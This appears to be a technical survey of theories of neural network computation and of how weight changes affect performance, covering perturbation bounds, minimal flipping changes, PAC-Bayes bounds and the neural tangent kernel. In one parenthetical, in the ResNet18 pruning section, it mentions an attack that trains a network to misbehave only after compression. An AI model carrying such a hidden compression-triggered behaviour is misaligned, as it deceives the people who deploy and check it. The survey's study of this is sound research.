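# Theories of how large neural networks compute, and of what a change in the weights does to performance

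## Networks, weights and what counts as an explanation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights by small repeated corrections until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. The network is usually written as f(x; θ), where x is the input, θ is the full list of weights and f is the rule that combines the two. Researchers ask how a particular θ produces the behaviour that people observe, and how performance changes when θ becomes θ + Δθ. Here Δθ, called a weight change or perturbation, is any difference between two settings of the weights, whatever caused it.

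*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida) describes a network as layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, multiplied by weights, and compares the sum with a threshold. In practice, a layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a grid of weights (a matrix), then applies a simple nonlinear step to each entry, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without the nonlinear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

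Large language models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. In every layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. A last matrix turns the final vector into one score for every token that could come next. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 family, gives enough dimensions to count the weights of the 8-billion model by hand. It has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, a feed-forward width of 14,336 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Each layer therefore has about 42 million attention weights and 176 million feed-forward weights, and all the layers together have 6.98 billion. The two tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores add 1.05 billion, which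 brings the total to 8.03 billion. The counts in model names are only approximate. The table of open models in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-7B at 7.62 billion weights and OLMo-2-7B at 7.30 billion. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion.

### Loss, perplexity and benchmark scores

The raw output scores are called logits. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate them with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax raises e to each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The margin is the top logit minus the runner-up, here 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

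Training reduces a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average surprise of the next token, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the surprise is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, about 2.27 for this one token, and lower is better. It is roughly the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss.

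A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, so it depends only on which answer the model ranks first. If a weight change lowers the logit for the correct token, "all", from 1.2 to 1.0, the loss on that token rises from 0.81 to 0.93, but "all" still ranks first and the score does not change. If the logit falls to 0.8, "the" ranks first and the model gets the question wrong.

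The same thing happens in real models. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports adding noise to six models and tracking the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Accuracy stayed at its original level until the divergence reached 0.01, then declined. Meta's team fitted an S-shaped curve to the relation between accuracy on a science benchmark and the log-probability of the correct answers. On the flat ends of such a curve, the loss can change a lot while accuracy barely changes.

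A score can also stay nearly the same because new errors offset corrected ones. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed models with their originals and found that similar proportions of answers flipped from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. But the flips don't always cancel. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared two copies of the model Gemma-3-4B, each with some of its weights set to zero by a different method. On grade-school mathematics, the copies' outputs had moved equally far from the original's, and nearly the same share of next-token choices had changed, yet one copy lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. How much worse a network gets therefore depends on whether one measures the loss, the individual decisions or the score.

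### Measuring a change

Four more quantities recur throughout the subject.

| Term | Meaning | Example with two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The list of slopes, one per weight: how fast a quantity rises as each weight rises | For the product of two weights, 2 and 3, the gradient is (3, 2). Add 0.01 to the first weight and the product rises by 0.03 |
| Frobenius norm | The root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries | With 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere: √(9 + 16) = 5 |
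| Spectral norm | The most a matrix can stretch a vector | For the same matrix: 4 |
| Lipschitz constant | The largest factor by which a change in one quantity can be multiplied in another | Two steps with constants 3 and 4, one after the other: at most 12 |

For a plain matrix multiplication, the Lipschitz constant from input to output is the spectral norm. The spectral and Frobenius norms of a weight change can be very different. Adding 0.001 to every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the width of the Llama model above, produces a change for which both norms are about 4.1. If the sign of each 0.001 is random instead, the Frobenius norm is still 4.1, but the spectral norm falls to roughly 0.13 because the changes mostly cancel out for any input vector. The greatest possible effect on the layer's output is then about thirty times smaller, even though each weight has moved by the same amount.

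### How weights change in practice

Some methods change the weights without using any training goal. Adding random noise, which researchers do mostly as a probe, moves each weight by an independent random amount. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits by rounding each to one of a small set of values (16 in a 4-bit format). Plain rounding picks the nearest value, so a weight within the range of the set moves by at most half the gap between neighbouring values. More careful methods choose the rounding to protect the network's outputs. Pruning sets selected weights to zero, so each pruned weight moves by its own size. Researchers usually prune the smallest weights or those that a scoring rule ranks as least useful.

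Other changes to the weights have a specific aim. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a narrower set of data, following the gradient of a loss. It includes the stages that Jurafsky and Martin describe after the first round of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and to prefer some answers over others. Targeted editing calculates a change to a few matrices to alter one thing, such as a stored fact. Merging averages the weights of several trained networks and is part of ordinary model building. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, describes running one training stage of a 32-billion-weight model twice, with the data in a different order each time, and averaging the resulting weights.

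Changes to the weights differ in direction as well as size, so a result about one kind may not apply to another. Felicio tested nine kinds, including rounding, pruning, noise and the removal of whole layers, and found that most disturb the margins much as random noise would. She warns against assuming the same of fine-tuning, which her main experiments did not include.

### Guarantee, prediction, explanation

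A theory of how networks compute, or of how weight changes affect performance, could provide a guarantee, an average-case prediction or an explanation. A guarantee, or worst-case bound, is a limit that holds for every weight change of a given size. An average-case prediction describes typical changes or typical networks and may not hold in particular cases. An explanation describes what the network's parts do and how they combine to produce the output.

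A network with three weights is enough to show that explaining how a network computes is different from explaining how a change in its weights affects performance. Suppose the network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes f = v · max(0, a·x₁ + b·x₂), with a = 1, b = −1 and v = 2. The output is twice the amount by which the first input exceeds the second, or zero if it does not. For the inputs 3 and 1, the output is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4.

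Now allow each weight to move by up to 0.1 either way. The output is greatest when all three weights rise, at 2.1 × (3.3 − 0.9) = 5.04, and least when all three fall, at 1.9 × (2.7 − 1.1) = 3.04. No allowed change can shift the output by more than 1.04 at this input, and that is a guarantee. For a prediction, toss a coin for each weight to decide whether it goes up or down by 0.1. Over the eight equally likely outcomes the output shifts by 0.60 on average, in one direction or the other. The same arithmetic for two other settings of the weights gives this:

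| Weights (a, b, v) | What the network computes | Output at (3, 1) | Largest shift | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 2) | Twice the excess of the first input over the second | 4 | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| (0, 2, 2) | Four times the second input, or zero if that is negative | 4 | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| (10, −10, 0.2) | Twice the excess of the first input over the second | 4 | 2.12 | 2.00 |

The first two networks agree in every number, yet one compares its inputs and the other ignores the first of them altogether. Someone who had both the guarantee and the prediction for this input could not tell which network they were looking at. The first and third compute the same function on all inputs, so the same description of their behaviour fits both, but the same small nudges shift the third more than three times as far on average. (Its v is only 0.2, and 0.1 is half of that.)

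A guaranteed limit can also be a poor prediction. If a procedure always moves only b, by exactly 0.1, the first network's output shifts by 0.20. The limit of 1.04 still holds, but it is nearly useless for predicting that shift. If a procedure instead changes the weights to raise the output, as fine-tuning can, it will push the shift towards 1.04, and the coin-toss average will not be a safe guide to the result.

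Felicio's study gives both a guarantee and a prediction for the share of positions in a text at which compressing a large model changes the top token. She relates this share to total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. She proves that the top token at a position can change only if the total variation there is at least half the gap in probability between the top two tokens. In the four-word example the gap is about 0.115, so at least 0.057 has to move. Lowering the logit of "all" to 1.0 moves only 0.049, so the theorem alone rules out a change in the top token.

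The theorem limits the share of flips over a whole text, but real compressed models reached a median of only 16% of that limit. Her measurements show a much tighter relationship. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, flips per unit of total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. A mathematical model based on random noise accounts for a ratio near one. She calls this ratio "explained, not guaranteed", and on computer code the median for one new model, Mistral-Nemo, dropped to 0.91. The explanation concerns the statistics of the outputs and does not identify which parts of a network do what.

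Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain trained networks by reverse-engineering them. Its typical product is a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that the field has not yet agreed on a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". This makes explanations harder to assess than bounds or predictions. Other people can check the proof of a bound and measure the error of a prediction, but the quality of an explanation still depends largely on human judgement.

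### Why access to the weights does not settle the matter

Anyone can download the weights of an open model and compute its exact output for any input. Roberts and Yaida therefore treat *how* a network computes as already understood, since all the instructions are available. For them, the unsolved question is *why* it computes one function and not another. Nobody can answer that by running the model on every possible prompt, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ prompts of just ten tokens.

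Simon and colleagues reach the same conclusion about training, where every weight, gradient and loss value is open to inspection. They write that the central challenge "is not *opacity*, but *complexity*", because the parts are known but their interactions are nonlinear, coupled and very numerous.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that a trained network has a short description. They argue that understanding has so far required compactness. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a compact way to evaluate a position in Go. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but its millions of trained weights hold what it has learned about a complicated world, whose peculiarities may not compress. They report that image-recognition networks are hard to shrink below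 about 100,000 free parameters, and that a person cannot read even the shrunken versions in any meaningful sense. Their argument rests on experience and is not a proof, and they allow that someone may find a useful intermediate language.

Roberts and Yaida, like Simon and colleagues, answer with a comparison from physics: a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, predict the behaviour of a box of steam well without anyone tracking its molecules. Lillicrap and Kording had already objected to that comparison in the case of brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry a lifetime's record. Trained weights seem more like the cells, since training sets the value of each and swapping two at random will generally change the function. The objection is strongest against the hope of a short description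 that could itself do the network's job. Simon and colleagues seek a more modest theory of coarse statistics that deliberately omits most of the detail, and they accept that it would be too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own.

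## Guaranteed limits on the effect of a weight change

A proof of such a limit traces the effect of the most damaging allowed weight change through the network layer by layer. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by 2 and then by 3, so that an input of 1 gives an output of 6. If both weights rise by 10%, the output becomes 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26, a rise of 21%. The two increases add up to 20%, and the remaining percentage point arises because the second increase acts on a signal that the first has already enlarged.

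With matrices, the argument needs two facts. A matrix W lengthens a vector by at most its spectral norm, ‖W‖. ReLU, the nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero, never lengthens a vector or moves two vectors further apart. Suppose changes in the earlier layers have already shifted the signal that reaches layer l. The layer passes this shift on, stretched by at most ‖W_l‖, and adds a new shift of at most ‖ΔW_l‖ times the length of the incoming signal. Write r_l for the relative change ‖ΔW_l‖/‖W_l‖. Repeating the step through all L layers gives

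‖f(x; θ + Δθ) − f(x; θ)‖ ≤ ‖x‖ · ‖W₁‖ ··· ‖W_L‖ · [(1 + r₁) ··· (1 + r_L) − 1]

The part before the brackets is an upper limit on the length of the original output, which it would reach only if every layer stretched the signal as much as it can. The part in brackets limits the change in the output, as a fraction of that upper limit. If each of 100 matrices changes by 1%, the part in brackets is 1.01¹⁰⁰ − 1 = 1.70, or about 170%, compared with 100% if the changes added up without compounding.

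No smaller factor holds for all changes, because raising each number in a chain of 100 positive numbers by 1% increases their product by exactly this factor. Similarly, in a real ReLU network without added constants, multiplying every matrix by 1.01 multiplies every logit by 2.70. But the ranking of the logits stays the same, so the network makes the same decisions as before.

Ordinary weight changes have effects far below the limit. A change reaches the limit only if the signal enters each layer in the direction that layer stretches most, every ΔW acts on it at full strength, and all the resulting shifts point the same way. If the hundred numbers in the chain each move by 1% up or down at random, the output typically moves by about 10%, because most of the shifts cancel. With matrices, the gap is much larger because the output can be far shorter than the ceiling. If each of 100 layers stretches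 the signal half as much as it could, the output is about 10³⁰ times shorter than the ceiling, so a limit of 170% of the ceiling is useless.

### Relative change, and what optimizers took from it

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, looked for a limit relative to the actual output instead of the ceiling. This takes extra assumptions, because if a network shrinks its signal almost to nothing, even a tiny shift is large by comparison. Their theorem covers plain stacks of layers. It assumes that the nonlinear step keeps every vector's length, and the distance between any two vectors, within α to β times the original value. It also assumes that no matrix involved stretches its most-stretched direction more than κ times as much as its least-stretched one. Then

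relative change in output ≤ (κ²β/α)^L · [(1 + r₁) ··· (1 + r_L) − 1]

where each r_l is now a ratio of Frobenius norms. The factor in front can be enormous. With κ = 2 and α = β, it is 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, for 16 layers. ReLU does not meet the first assumption at all: it turns any vector of negative numbers into zero, so α would have to be 0.

Bernstein and colleagues then set the factor to 1. They treated ReLU as if it always passed on half of its input and the matrices as if they stretched all directions equally, and they applied the bracket to the gradient of the loss. They call the result "deep relative trust" and label it a modelling assumption. It predicts how fast the gradient becomes unreliable as the weights move, and only its form comes from the theorem.

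The prediction was tested on networks of 2 and 16 layers that classify handwritten digits. At ten points in training, all the weights were moved along the gradient by increasing relative amounts. The loss and the change in the gradient grew roughly exponentially in the 16-layer network and much less in the 2-layer network. If the assumption holds, a step straight down the gradient must lower the loss as long as the relative change in every layer stays below 2^(1/L) − 1, where L is the number of layers. This limit is 41% for 2 layers, 4.4% for 16 and 0.7% for 100.

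The optimizer Fromage, which is based on this result, changes every layer by the same relative amount at each step. With that amount initially set to 1%, Fromage did better in training than ordinary gradient descent on four standard tasks, and better than the popular optimizer Adam on three of them. Adam did better on the fourth, a transformer language model, where it reached a perplexity of 36.8 and Fromage reached 66.1.

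*Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) points out that Fromage's use of the Frobenius norm causes trouble in wide layers. A random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix spreads its Frobenius norm over thousands of directions, whereas a gradient update can concentrate in very few. An update along a single direction with 1% of the matrix's Frobenius norm has about 32% of its spectral norm, and the mismatch grows with width. Large and colleagues therefore measure each layer's change in a rescaled spectral norm. To measure a change to the whole network, they weight each layer's value by how sensitive the later layers are to their input, then take the largest. When they used this norm to rescale Adam's updates, the best learning rate for small GPT-style models stayed roughly the same as they varied width and depth.

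The optimizer Muon applies a related idea. It keeps the directions of an update but makes the update stretch all of them equally. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) sets out Bernstein and Laker Newhouse's 2024 justification that, to a first approximation, no other update with the same spectral norm lowers the loss faster. Each step has a known spectral norm, so it can shift a layer's output by at most a known fraction of the input's length. Engineers have used Muon to train a 16-billion-weight language model on 5.7 trillion tokens, according to *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (2025). *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) points out that Muon limits the individual steps but leaves the weights themselves unconstrained.

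In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) capped the weights as well, to test whether a transformer could have a small guaranteed sensitivity and still perform well. Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so they modified it. Because the network's exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute, they combined the limits of its separate parts into an upper limit on how much a change in the input can change the output. Sensitivity to the input matters for weight changes too, because a change in an early layer alters the input to every later one.

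With this limit held below 10, a transformer of 145 million weights predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the 39.4% required letting the limit rise to 10²⁶⁴. The model's measured behaviour was far less extreme than that, and its largest internal activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, against 148,480 in the unconstrained model. The method did much better on a small image classifier, where a network with a limit of 15.2 was as accurate as an ordinary one with a limit of about 7,619. Multiplying layer norms can therefore give a useful limit for a small network trained to keep that limit low, but for the language model that matched the unconstrained accuracy, the limit was too large to be useful, even though the model was far smaller than those in general use.

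### The smallest change that alters an answer

Another approach is to look for the smallest weight change that alters a given answer. Any smaller change leaves that answer the same. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng et al., 2020) computes regions around the trained weights within which a prediction cannot change. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai et al., 2021) bounds the margin between two classes after weight changes of limited size. When only one layer changes, this bound multiplies the norms of all later layers, so it has the same weakness as other bounds that multiply layer norms.

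In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) derive an exact formula for the smallest change to one layer's weights that makes the network produce chosen logits on a given input. Working backwards from those logits through the later layers gives the output that the layer would need. The weight change ΔW must then satisfy ΔW z = d, where z is the vector that enters the layer and d is the needed output minus the present one. The smallest Frobenius norm that such a change can have is ‖d‖/‖z‖, and the matrix d zᵀ/‖z‖² has exactly that norm.

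In the earlier four-word example, "all" leads "the" by 0.3. Suppose that the vector z entering the model's last matrix is (3, 4), which has length 5. The smallest change to the logits that ties the two words lowers the logit for "all" by 0.15 and raises the logit for "the" by 0.15, so d has length 0.212. The smallest change to the matrix that produces this tie has norm 0.212/5 = 0.042. It subtracts (0.018, 0.024) from the row of weights for "all" and adds the same amounts to the row for "the". Any change to this matrix with a smaller norm leaves "all" ahead of "the".

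For several inputs at once, the formula becomes

ΔW* = D Z⁺

Here the columns of Z are the vectors that enter the layer, the columns of D are the required shifts, and Z⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Z, the closest thing a non-square matrix has to an inverse. The columns of D are zero for answers that should stay the same, so the rank of the change (the number of independent directions it acts on) is at most the number of answers it alters. The change can be large when inputs that require different shifts enter the layer as nearly parallel vectors.

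The formula assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, so that one can work backwards from the chosen logits to a nearby signal that produces them. ReLU can break this assumption because it turns all negative numbers into zero. The formula still holds if every number entering the ReLU steps is positive both before and after the change. Otherwise, Evans and Tanner use a substitute for the inverse, which gives a change that works but may not be the smallest. Its size can't serve as a safety limit, because a smaller change might do the same damage. Even without ReLU, many signals can produce the same logits when the later layers reduce a long vector to a few scores, and the formula then gives the smallest change for only one of them. Evans and Tanner have no closed form for changes to several layers at once. They prove only that allowing more layers to change never raises the minimum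 total change.

They checked the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. The network uses a variant of ReLU that is invertible because it shrinks negative numbers instead of deleting them. For each layer in turn, they calculated the theoretical minimum change for one point, then trained that layer alone to flip the point's class, with a penalty on the size of the change. Seven of the fifteen runs produced a flip, and the change was never below the minimum. The closest was a change of 0.110 in layer 4, where the minimum was 0.104. The theory does not fully guarantee this result, because the formula gives the minimum change for reaching one particular set of logits, while the training runs could flip the class in any way. The calculated change is the smallest for any flip between the two classes only in the last layer.

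### A margin bound for all layers at once

To cover changes in every layer and in any architecture, Evans and Tanner prove a looser result. Any weight change that flips a correct answer must satisfy

margin ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

Here ‖Δθ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, and L is a Lipschitz constant of the logits with respect to the weights, for a fixed input. If the right-hand side is smaller than the margin, the answer cannot change.

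For another class to overtake the top one, the gap between their logits has to close by at least the margin. The gap closes most for a given distance moved when the two logits move by equal amounts s in opposite directions. It then closes by 2s, while the list of logits moves a distance of √2·s. The gap can therefore close by at most √2 times the distance the logits move, which is at most L‖Δθ‖. In the example with z = (3, 4), L is 5, so a flip needs a weight change of at least 0.3/(√2 × 5) = 0.042, the same as in the exact formula.

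The bound also did well on a ten-layer network without nonlinear steps. The researchers changed the target class of one training point and retrained the network with a penalty on moving the weights. The changes to single layers were never smaller than the bound and closely followed its trend from layer to layer. Part of the reason is that the researchers calculated L by multiplying the later matrices together and taking the norm of the product. This accounts for the fact that the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the direction the next layer stretches most. Multiplying the separate norms would generally have given a larger L and a weaker bound. With ReLU between the layers, no single product of matrices covers every case, because ReLU sets different entries to zero as the weights change.

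They next applied the bound to ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, for a single image with a margin of 2.55. They set growing shares of the weights to zero, smallest first. (The paper's main application is an attack in which someone trains a network to misbehave only after compression, and this network had undergone such training.)

| Weights pruned | Size of change, ‖Δθ‖ | Bound, √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖ | Margin after pruning |
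|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

At 10% pruning, the bound was below the margin, so the answer could not flip. At 12%, the bound no longer ruled out a flip, although the margin had not measurably changed. The answer flipped at 17%, where the bound was 72.87, nearly 29 times the original margin.

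Evans and Tanner describe the result as "a provable threshold under the model and assumptions considered". The theorem is sound, but their value of L is an estimate. The theorem requires an L that holds all the way from the original weights to the pruned ones. They calculated theirs, about 564, from the Jacobian (the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every weight) at the original weights, and these slopes can steepen as the weights move.

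A certificate based on the slopes at the starting weights can be wrong. Suppose the output is the product of two weights, both equal to 1. The slopes are (1, 1), so L is √2. Raising both weights to 2 is a change of length √2, so the certificate would limit the shift in output to √2 × √2 = 2. But the output goes from 1 to 4, a shift of 3.

The numerical method can also underestimate L, though by less. It searches step by step for the direction in weight space that moves the logits most, and its value for L is too low if it stops early. Neither problem is likely to matter at 10% pruning, because the change is tiny and L would have to be about 58% higher than the estimate before the bound reached the margin. The conclusion is therefore plausible for this image, but not certified.

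When the exact weight change is known and affects only the last matrix, its effect can be calculated exactly, so no bound is needed. Low-rank compression keeps only the directions in which a matrix stretches vectors most, and Evans and Tanner give an exact formula for how much of the margin is lost when the last layer is compressed this way. For one ordinary image with a margin of 19.24, cutting the last matrix of ResNet18 from rank 10 to rank 6 reduced the margin by 6.00, so the network's answer did not change.

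They also estimated how far low-rank compression could go in Phi-2, a Microsoft language model whose full rank is 2,560. The exact formula does not apply to a transformer, so they replaced the later layers with a linear approximation around the current weights. On the samples they considered, this linearized formula suggested that compression to about rank 1,900 would leave the outputs unchanged. The margin bound gave a higher rank, about 2,100. They call the linearized version a sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate. The margin bound has the same gap as before if its L comes from slopes at a single point. A rank that is safe for one set of weights also may not be safe for another. The paper reports results for two copies of Phi-2 that were fine-tuned differently. When one feed-forward matrix in every layer was compressed to rank 2,000, one copy kept its 91.0% accuracy on a question-answering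 task, while the other fell from 87.5% to 55.0%.

### From tolerance of noise to error on new data

Margin bounds apply to inputs that have already been chosen. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") use a network's tolerance of random weight changes to put an upper limit on its error on unseen data. If a network still works after small random changes to all its weights, the weights do not need to be very precise, which leaves the network less room to have memorised its training examples.

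To apply the idea, fix some reference weights θ₀ and a noise level σ before looking at the data. Train the network on n independent examples to get θ, then add random noise of size σ to every weight. In one common form, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples:

average error on new data ≤ average training error + √{[‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n)}

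Both averages are over the noise. The fraction ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2σ²) is the KL divergence between two distributions of weights, one centred on the trained network and the other on the reference. Suppose training on 10,000 examples has moved the weights a distance of 10 from the reference, and δ = 5%. For σ = 0.1, the square root adds 50 percentage points to the training error. If the network still performs well with noise of σ = 0.5, we can use that value instead, and the square root adds only 10 points.

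With billions of weights, the penalty is usually far too large for the bound to be useful. If 8 billion weights have each moved by about σ, the KL divergence is 4 billion, and bringing the penalty down to 50 points would take 8 billion independent examples. Researchers call a bound vacuous when it is no better than a trivial limit, such as an error of at most 100%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that many standard applications of PAC-Bayes to the weights of language models are vacuous, and instead derives non-vacuous bounds for the choice of a prompt.

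Compressing the model also reduces the penalty. With a suitable choice of reference, the KL term grows in proportion to the number of bits needed to store the model. Storing each weight in 2 bits instead of 16 divides the KL term by eight and the penalty by about 2.8. Lotfi and colleagues used this type of compression in 2024 to get a non-vacuous bound for Llama 2. Than and Phan (2025) object in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification to the trained models* that this bound holds for the 2-bit copies and may not hold for the original model. Many of the earlier bounds they survey apply only to networks with random noise in their weights, and people normally use networks without that noise.

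Work from 2026 has moved to narrower settings. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers language models used as judges, and adopts a variant of the bound that gave the tightest certificates in that setting. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses training in which a program can check the model's answers. Some of these bounds are non-trivial, but the clearest cases for language models concern a compressed copy or the choice of a prompt rather than the full-precision weights that people download. None of the bounds gives the effect of a particular weight change, because noise tolerance is a measured input to the bound.

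Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, tried to calculate the noise tolerance instead of measuring it. They built a small transformer by hand for tasks on strings of zeros and ones, and worked out the size of its weights and how sharply its loss rises around them. Their bound covers any trained network that fits the training data, provided its weights are no larger and its loss rises no more sharply than the hand-built network's. They assume this condition instead of proving it, although the networks they trained were better on both measures by a factor of roughly 100. For one task on strings of 20 digits, the bound becomes non-vacuous at 8,192 examples if they measure one of its terms on the hand-built network, and at about 2 billion if they calculate every term. Only about a million such strings exist.

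## Theories of very wide networks

A worst-case bound must allow for every layer stretching the signal as far as it can. This almost never happens in a layer with thousands of randomly weighted neurons, because most of the random differences between neurons cancel out. Theories of wide networks use this cancellation to calculate what a typical network does as the width n, the number of neurons per layer, grows without limit.

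### Why width makes the mathematics easier

A neuron adds up n incoming signals, each multiplied by a weight. Training starts from random weights, usually with a typical size of 1/√n so that the sum stays about the same size at any width. A sum of many independent random terms follows a bell curve, almost regardless of how the individual terms are distributed. A theorist can therefore describe a wide layer by the mean and variance of that curve, without knowing the individual weights. Averages over the layer also vary less as it gets wider. For example, the mean squared signal varies from one random start to another by very roughly 1/√n of its value, which is 10% for 100 neurons and 1.6% for 4,096.

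Roberts and Yaida write the output of a trained network as a Taylor series around its starting weights. The series is the starting output, plus the slope times the weight change, plus terms in higher powers of that change. For a general function, this is intractable because the series has infinitely many terms, all of them depend on the random starting weights, and the weight change depends on every detail of training. In the limit of infinite width, the terms beyond the slope term vanish and the training equations have an exact solution.

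A network with one hidden layer is enough to see why the later terms vanish. Take

f(x) = (1/√n) · [v₁φ(w₁x) + ··· + vₙφ(wₙx)]

where φ is a smooth nonlinear step and x and all the weights are about 1 in size. (The factor 1/√n does the job of making the weights themselves small.) The slope of f with respect to any single weight is then about 1/√n. To change f by 1, training has to move each weight by only about 1/√n in the direction of its slope, because each weight then contributes about 1/n and there are n neurons. The second-order terms contain the square of the movement, 1/n, times a second derivative of about 1/√n. Added over n neurons, they come to at most about 1/√n. With 10,000 neurons, they are about 1% of the main effect.

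### The neural tangent kernel

Without the later terms, the effect of a weight change is a dot product:

f(x; θ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ) · Δθ

The linear estimate multiplies each weight's change by its slope and adds up the results. In the earlier example, the weights are 2 and 3, and their product has the gradient (3, 2). If the weights change by 0.01 and −0.02, the estimated change in the product is 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01, and the true change is −0.0102. If both weights increase by 1, the estimated change is 5, but the true change is 6.

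The formula also describes training. Suppose the network's output on a training example x′ is too high by an amount e. With squared loss and learning rate η, a gradient step changes the weights by −η · e · ∇f(x′), up to a constant. The output on any other input x then changes by

−η · e · K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much training on one input affects the output on another. If K(x′, x′) is 4 and K(x, x′) is 2, a training step on x′ that raises the output on x′ by 1 also raises the output on x by 0.5.

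In an ordinary network the gradients, and with them K, change as training goes on. At infinite width K stays fixed, so training becomes a form of linear regression. If training with squared loss and small steps runs until the network fits its examples, the result is

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · (Y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the network before training, X is the set of training inputs, Y holds the desired outputs, and K(X, X) is the table of kernel values for every pair of training inputs. We can calculate this without running the training. Simon and colleagues report that theorists who also account for the structure of the data can accurately predict how well such a model will do on new examples.

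Even in a very wide network, however, some weight changes have nonlinear effects. The derivation above relied on training moving each weight less as the network gets wider. Rounding moves each weight by a fraction of its size that does not depend on width. In the same one-layer network, random changes of 10% per weight produce a first-order effect of about 0.1 and a second-order effect of about 0.01. The second-order effect is a tenth of the first-order effect whether the layer has a hundred neurons or a million.

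### Lazy and rich training

Training in the NTK limit hardly changes the hidden layers, because each weight moves so little. Roberts and Yaida show that in the strict limit the hidden signals stay exactly as they were at random initialization. Such a network can learn to combine random features of its input, but it can't develop new ones. Theorists call this "lazy" training. Real networks do develop new features, and according to Simon and colleagues, the linearized theory often overestimates how many examples real networks need.

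Multiplying the sum in the one-layer network by 1/n instead of 1/√n avoids this. Each slope is then about 1/n, so to change the output by 1, training must move each weight by about 1, which is as much as the weight's own size. The second-order terms are then as large as the first-order ones, and the hidden layer changes substantially. This is called "rich" training, and it still occurs as the width goes to infinity.

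Width alone does not determine which of the two applies. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 hidden neurons is trained to match the output of one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three neurons. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

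### Tests on fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so the proof for random initial weights does not cover it. But fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the linear formula might still hold.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights. They used 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class, and drew five random sets of examples for each. They turned every task into filling in a blank. To classify a film review, for example, the model chose between words such as "great" and "terrible". They compared ordinary fine-tuning with kernel regression, which uses only the gradients at the pretrained weights.

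| Task, 64 examples per class | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
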